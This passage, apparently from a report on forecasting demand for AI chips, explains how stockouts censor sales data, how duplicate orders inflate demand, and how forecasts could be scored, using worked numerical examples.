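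Averaging past sales underestimates demand because, as *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) points out, limited stock cuts off the highest values. The Kaplan-Meier method corrects for this by spreading each sold-out period's weight across the higher levels of demand seen when stock remained. Suppose a seller sold 40, 60 and 80 units in three quarters with stock left over, and 50 in a quarter when it sold out. The simple average is 57.5. The method treats demand in the sold-out quarter as equally likely to have been 60 or 80, which raises the average to 62.5.

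Forecasters can estimate demand in sold-out periods from sales in other periods only if some of those periods ended with stock left over. Bray and colleagues treated supermarket sales as demand except on days when a store's stock was in its lowest tenth, when they treated demand as unknown. This left them with about 90 percent of their data. The same rule applied to AI chips would discard nearly every recent quarter, leaving almost nothing from which to estimate demand in the discarded quarters.

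More sales data of the same kind would not help. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, studied a seller who must choose how much to stock using only past sales. They proved that the seller can learn the best quantity only if it has stocked at least that much before. For example, if a missing unit costs three times as much as an unwanted one, the seller should stock enough to meet demand 75 percent of the time. If its largest past stock met demand only 60 percent of the time, the seller could not learn how much more to stock, even from an unlimited number of sales records.

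A proof in *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) shows why. It can be applied to factories that can make 50 million H100e a year, when demand might be as high as 80 million. The factories would sell 50 million a year whether annual demand was 50 million or 80 million. Because the sales records would be identical, any single estimate of demand must be wrong by at least 15 million in one of the two cases. An estimate of 65 million minimizes the worst error, but the sales data provide no evidence for it.

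Hssaine and Sinclair's method first tests whether the data can identify the best quantity. If they can, it estimates that quantity from the periods with the most stock. If they clearly can't, it chooses a compromise that limits the worst possible loss. If the test is inconclusive, it chooses the largest past stock. A compute forecaster could similarly use shipments while capacity is the limit and then switch to a range of demand scenarios.

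*The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) also estimates a range for demand instead of a single number. The analyst chooses how much demand in sold-out periods can differ from demand in other periods, and the range widens as that limit is raised. This makes the assumption explicit, which is useful for AI chips because buyers probably want the most chips when supply is shortest.

Shortages also push buyers toward substitutes. A cloud company that can't get NVIDIA's chips may buy AMD's, and AMD's sales then overstate how many customers prefer its products. *Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data* (Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff, 2012) estimates lost and substitute demand from sales and product availability, but its method also requires the seller's market share from another source. The method in *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (2026)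 requires no outside information, but it relies on accurate inventory records, which forecasters of AI compute don't have. The problem is smaller for forecasts of the world total, which include chips from every maker.

### Recovering demand from inflated orders

Orders have the opposite bias from sales, so together they can give upper and lower bounds on demand. In Armony and Plambeck's method, a supplier that can identify its customers pairs orders that the same customer placed with different distributors at about the same time, then counts each pair once. If 200 of 1,000 orders are duplicates, real demand is 800. The supplier has to correct its count of cancellations in the same way.

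Outsiders can't match the orders to find duplicates, but they can use the same model to set a lower bound on real demand. If two suppliers are always sold out and up to half of customers order from both, orders of 80 million imply real demand of 53 million to 80 million. Even the lower figure exceeds the example's capacity limit of 50 million, so duplicates on this scale would not change the forecast for the coming year, but they would matter a great deal for the year when capacity reaches 80 million, because real demand could be below that.

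Real demand could still fall outside the range. Some customers may order from three memory makers, which would lower the bottom of the range. Others may have given up without ordering, in which case real demand would exceed orders. The model also assumes that customers know what they need, and removing duplicate orders cannot correct a cloud company's honest overestimate of its own growth.

### Data that would let forecasters score the procedure

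To find out whether the corrections help, forecasters would need records of what people expected at each date as well as what happened, because later revisions make a trend look clearer than it was at the time. Cohen and colleagues had such records for one toolmaker, whose customer predicted every quarter how many machines it would buy in each of the next seven quarters. They could compare nine successive forecasts with the eventual purchases.

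| Steps | Data needed | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments and compute in use | The dates when each batch of chips ships and starts running | Estimates of shipments, and occasional disclosures of power |
| Capacity limits | Suppliers' plans as first announced, and their later output | Company statements, and outside estimates of packaging since the end of 2023 |
| Discounts on orders | Orders by contract type, and how many became purchases | Two studies of equipment orders from around 2000 |
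| Scenarios and weights | Dated probabilities and warning signs across several booms | Three industry-wide slumps since 2000, without dated probabilities |

The last two rows are the weakest. NVIDIA and TSMC could fill in much of the third row by publishing, after a delay of a few years, what share of each year's non-binding requests became purchases, but they have little commercial reason to do so.

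Arief built an open benchmark for the bullwhip effect because none existed, modeled on competitions that gave forecasting researchers shared data and rules. The benchmark assumes unlimited capacity, so it can't be used to test the third step. In its results, an ordering rule that reduced total amplification from 427 to 16 also left the supplier farthest from the customer short of stock half the time. A forecasting method could likewise look accurate on annual shipments and still do badly on growth or on the chance of a late date, so forecasters should score all three.

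Probability forecasts take the longest to judge. A common measure is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If no pause comes, a forecaster who said 30 percent scores 0.09 and one who ignored the possibility scores 0. If a pause does come, they score 0.49 and 1. If 30 percent is the correct probability, the first forecaster will average 0.21 and the second 0.30, but the second will still score better in seven cases out of ten. Chip slumps are too rare for forecasts of one industry total to show soon which forecaster is better. Scoring memory, processors and equipment separately would provide more cases, though fewer independent ones than it seems, because their slumps often come together.
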